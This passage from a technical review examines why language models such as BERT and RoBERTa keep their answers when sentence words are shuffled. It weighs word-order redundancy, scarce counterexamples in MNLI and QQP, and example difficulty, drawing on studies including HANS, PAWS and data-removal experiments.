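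Length is another confound. Sinha and colleagues found that correct answers stayed correct after shuffling somewhat more often when sentences were short, and ANLI's premises are several sentences long. Length may also explain why the model they had trained on MNLI kept more of its correct answers after shuffling on SNLI (76%) than on MNLI (71%), even though SNLI was slightly harder for it (88.3% accuracy against 90.6%).

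A better test would use a single dataset. Researchers could group MNLI's test pairs by how often one set of models gets them wrong, then shuffle their words and measure how many of a different model's correct answers stay correct in each group. They should compare only pairs of similar length.

### When the words already reveal the order

Word order often repeats information that the words already carry. If someone shuffles "The cat is chasing two balls", a reader can still tell who is chasing what, because balls don't chase cats and "is" needs a singular subject. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) proposed that this redundancy explains why models give the same answers after the words are shuffled.

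They measured it with pointwise mutual information. For a sentence $s$ and a shuffled copy $t$,

$$\text{pmi}(s;t) = \log_2 \frac{q(s \mid t)}{p(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability a language model assigns to the sentence on its own, and $q(s \mid t)$ is the probability a second model assigns to it after seeing the shuffled words. If seeing the shuffled words raises the probability of the original sentence from one in a million to one in two, the score is about 19. A high score means the words nearly determine their order.

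For the second model, Chen and colleagues trained the language model T5 to restore the word order of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each shuffled in six ways. An imperfect model underestimates the mutual information on average, so sentences may be more redundant than estimated.

The reordering model was checked on two sets of 1,000 simple sentences. In sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one noun could be the thrower, it restored the order with an accuracy of 0.948. In sentences like "Sam beats John", its accuracy was 0.506, about what we would expect if both orders were equally likely. The model therefore responds to the clues that make word order redundant.

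In their main test, the researchers checked whether RoBERTa keeps its answer more often when a sentence has a high score. They used examples from seven tasks, including only those that RoBERTa had answered correctly. They fitted a Bayesian logistic regression that controlled for sentence length and let the intercept and the strength of the effect vary by task. The estimated effect was 1.87, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67.

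Chen and colleagues describe this effect as significant, but the interval includes zero. In a logistic regression, a coefficient of 1.87 means that each one-unit increase in the predictor multiplies the odds of an unchanged answer by about 6.5, and the ends of the interval correspond to multipliers of 0.9 and 39. The result favours redundancy, but it is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

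The effect of redundancy also varied greatly by task. It was almost absent on SST-2 and MRPC, where RoBERTa usually kept its answer whatever the redundancy score. It was large on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and on COPA, which asks which of two sentences better fits a premise. On RTE, RoBERTa's consistency was close to chance when the score was low.

The flat result on SST-2 makes sense, because one word can make a review's label obvious even when nobody could reconstruct the sentence. The score measures whether the exact order can be recovered, but word order can be redundant even when it can't be. For example, the reordering model turned "Germany is the powerhouse of the EU" into "the powerhouse of the EU is Germany". The original sentence got a low score even though the new order kept its meaning. The lost order did matter when a question about how a Trump presidency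 would affect India became one about Donald Trump as president of India.

### How often people need word order

Experiments with people suggest that redundancy is common in ordinary text. For *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took the subject, verb and object from several hundred real English sentences. They removed grammatical endings that would give the answer away, showed people the verb and the two nouns in random order, and asked who or what was doing the action. In four versions of the experiment, people were right 88–90% of the time. Russian speakers tested in Russian were right 87% of the time.

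Mistakes were more common when both nouns were people, as in "Petrarch meets Laura", which is equally plausible with the names swapped. The hardest sentences had an inanimate subject and a living object, such as "shops have owners", because people tend to expect the living thing to act. The easiest had a person acting on a thing, as in "guys cooked food".

The researchers conclude that grammar is needed to identify the subject in at most 10–15% of such sentences. That may be too low, since a guess between two nouns is right half the time. If people either knew the answer or guessed, 89% accuracy would mean that they knew it for 78% of sentences and guessed on the other 22%. However, the experiment left out sentences with pronouns, which made up 85% of the English sample. English pronouns often show their role by their form, as "she" and "her" do. When Mahowald and colleagues include these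 sentences, they estimate that word order is redundant about 95% of the time.

They draw the connection to shuffling studies themselves. If most sentences don't need word order, a model that ignores it will lose only a few points on average, even though it fails on nearly every sentence that does.

However, the experiment covers only who did what to whom. A full sentence also has modifiers and subordinate clauses, and readers have to work out where each one belongs. Knowing that dogs chew bones helps much less with 20 scrambled words than with three. The two NLI experts who labeled fully shuffled MNLI pairs for Sinha and colleagues often got them wrong.

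Redundancy is an alternative to the easy-example explanation because it comes from language itself rather than from how people built a dataset. Even in a test with equal numbers of easy and hard examples, the order of most sentences could still be inferred from their words. The two explanations may overlap, since sentences with predictable roles are probably also easier to understand, but Chen and colleagues did not compare their scores with any measure of difficulty.

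### Rare counterexamples in training data

A model could also be insensitive to word order because it rarely needed word order to get its training examples right.

One rule that ignores word order is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that is missing from the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can handle these by detecting negation, so it learns little about word order from them. That leaves 128 clearer counterexamples in a training set of 392,702 examples.

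McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test whether models had learned the rule. It contains 30,000 pairs made from templates, and half of the pairs break the rule or a narrower version of it. BERT was about 84% accurate on MNLI. On HANS, it correctly labeled nearly all the pairs that follow the rule but did far worse than chance on the rest. Its accuracy was 0% on pairs like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

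BERT does well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object, so the researchers thought its errors on HANS came largely from its training data. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% on HANS and 92% on MNLI, while three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether or not the correct answer was entailment, so they weren't following the same rule as BERT.

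The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%. Most models now did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The exception was a bag-of-words model, which still failed where order mattered because it cannot represent word order.

Some of the gain may have come from learning the templates. When McCoy and colleagues withheld certain types of example from the added data, BERT handled some of the missing types well but scored 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis. The added data still included passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis, so BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment.

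The PAWS pairs are closer to natural text. QQP has about 1,000 question pairs with exactly the same words, and 80% of them are paraphrases, so training on QQP favors treating matching words as matching meaning. After Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy on new PAWS pairs rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, while a bag-of-words model's accuracy rose only from 29% to 30%. BERT's QQP score stayed at 90.5%.

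Across the training and test pairs made from QQP, 31.3% are paraphrases. If the test pairs alone have a similar share, the starting score of 33.5% is close to what a model would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. Calling none of them paraphrases would then score about 69%, so the final 85.0% is less impressive than a 51-point rise would normally be. Still, BERT reached 90.4% on Wikipedia pairs after training on them, and paraphrases and non-paraphrases are closer to balanced in that set.

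BERT's QQP score did not change even though the model had learned to use word order in a way it previously hadn't, so QQP's ordinary test examples did not measure the difference.

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) removed counterexamples from the training data. This gives stronger evidence than adding data, which can fix a problem without showing what caused it. They sorted MNLI's contradiction and neutral examples by how many of the hypothesis words appear in the premise, then removed those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and after a cut of 6.4% most pretrained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect, so the models had learned whatever they knew about these cases from a small part of the training set.

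Tu and colleagues counted 727 MNLI examples that contradict the overlap rule, more than the 261 in the earlier count, presumably because they matched words differently. Both counts are less than 0.2% of the data.

BERT also took longer to learn the counterexamples. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Its training loss on HANS-like examples took more than 15 passes to approach zero. These examples would therefore tend to count as hard under Elgaar and Amiri's average loss. This is the best support for a link between difficulty and word order.

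A few hundred examples aren't always enough to make a model sensitive to word order. Tu and colleagues found only 247 pairs in QQP with the same words and different meanings, and pretrained models fine-tuned on QQP did no better than about 43% on PAWS. When they trained models on examples like those in each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to around 90% with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences, averaging 21 words rather than 9, and have more complex grammar.

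### Training on more hard examples

If the surplus of easy training examples causes the problem, a training set with more hard examples should reduce it. To test this, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, sorted MNLI's training examples by confidence and variability, the measures from *Dataset Cartography*, and found that most were easy to learn. They then trained models on a portion of the easy examples followed by increasing numbers of hard ones, and tested them on HANS.

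For RoBERTa-large, a training set about a quarter the size of MNLI gave good results on both MNLI and HANS, but adding another 13% of the data eliminated the gain on HANS. None of the subsets tested worked for BERT. Training on "ambiguous" examples, where the model's confidence varies from one training pass to the next, didn't work for either model.

This tests the training-imbalance explanation fairly directly, and the results give it little support. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that MNLI has so few counterexamples that it is hard to find the right subset reliably. An example may be hard because of a rare word, a disputed label or a mistake, none of which would teach a model to use word order.

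Model size made a more consistent difference. With ordinary training on all of MNLI, the smallest version of BERT scored 50% on HANS, which is chance, while the largest RoBERTa scored 82%. All the models were fine-tuned on the same mix of easy and hard examples, so that mix can't be the only factor in whether a model uses word order. RoBERTa was also pretrained on far more text, so size may not explain the whole gap.

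### Making models more sensitive to order

HANS and PAWS use grammatical sentences, so a model that does well on them might still accept randomly shuffled words. Two teams tried to change how models respond to shuffled sentences.

Before the usual fine-tuning on each GLUE task, Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect whether two random words had been swapped in a sentence from that task's dataset. It learned to do this with about 95% accuracy.

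| Task | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.38 | 0.72 | +1.0 |
| MRPC | 0.32 | 0.54 | +0.1 |
| SST-2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.3 |
| QQP | 0.25 | 0.46 | +0.1 |
| QNLI | 0.18 | 0.35 | +0.1 |

The accuracy changes are averages over five runs. Sensitivity to word order rose by between 48% and 94%, depending on the task, although the GLUE training examples were the same. A surplus of easy examples evidently doesn't prevent a model from becoming sensitive to word order, though it may fail to encourage that sensitivity. The tiny changes in accuracy also suggest that using word order does little to improve scores on these tests.

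Sinha and colleagues added a shuffled copy of each MNLI example to the training data and trained RoBERTa to spread its probability evenly over the three labels for that copy. Accuracy on normal MNLI barely changed, at 90.8% compared with 90.5% with standard training. Maximum accuracy, the share of examples with at least one correctly labeled shuffle out of 100, fell from 98.4% to 32.8%.

The second figure, a maximum accuracy of about one third, is what we would expect if the model gave almost every shuffled pair the same label. If it had guessed separately on each of the 100 copies, maximum accuracy would have been close to 100%. It had learned to recognise jumbled text and give a fixed answer, which doesn't require a better understanding of normal sentences. On ANLI, its accuracy rose slightly in the first round and fell slightly in the other two.

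The same team trained RoBERTa on MNLI with every sentence shuffled and tested it on normal text. It scored 87.7%, only about 3 points below the 90.6% of a model trained on normal text. On ANLI's first round, training on shuffled sentences lowered the score by 9 points, although both models did poorly there. It caused no loss on the other two rounds.

### Difficulty and counterexamples as separate causes

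The removal experiment is good evidence that the number of counterexamples affects whether a model uses word order. It is weaker evidence about the effect of difficulty, because removing counterexamples also removes some examples that are slow to learn. The PAWS experiment has the same problem, since the added pairs were both order-dependent and hard for BERT.

Researchers could separate the effect of difficulty from that of counterexamples to the overlap rule by fine-tuning the same model on four MNLI training sets of equal size. Each set would have a different combination of many or few hard examples and many or almost no counterexamples. If difficulty matters by itself, models trained on more hard examples should be more sensitive to shuffling even when counterexamples are scarce. The unstable results from Bhargava and colleagues suggest the effect of difficulty would be small.

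Fine-tuning data also can't be the whole explanation for newer language models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, six models that answered MNLI questions from a short instruction, without fine-tuning on the task, kept 32–52% of their above-chance performance after shuffling. Their training text may have included NLI examples, but they weren't trained for several passes on MNLI's particular mix. Redundancy in the sentences, or test examples that don't require word order, could affect both these models and the older ones.
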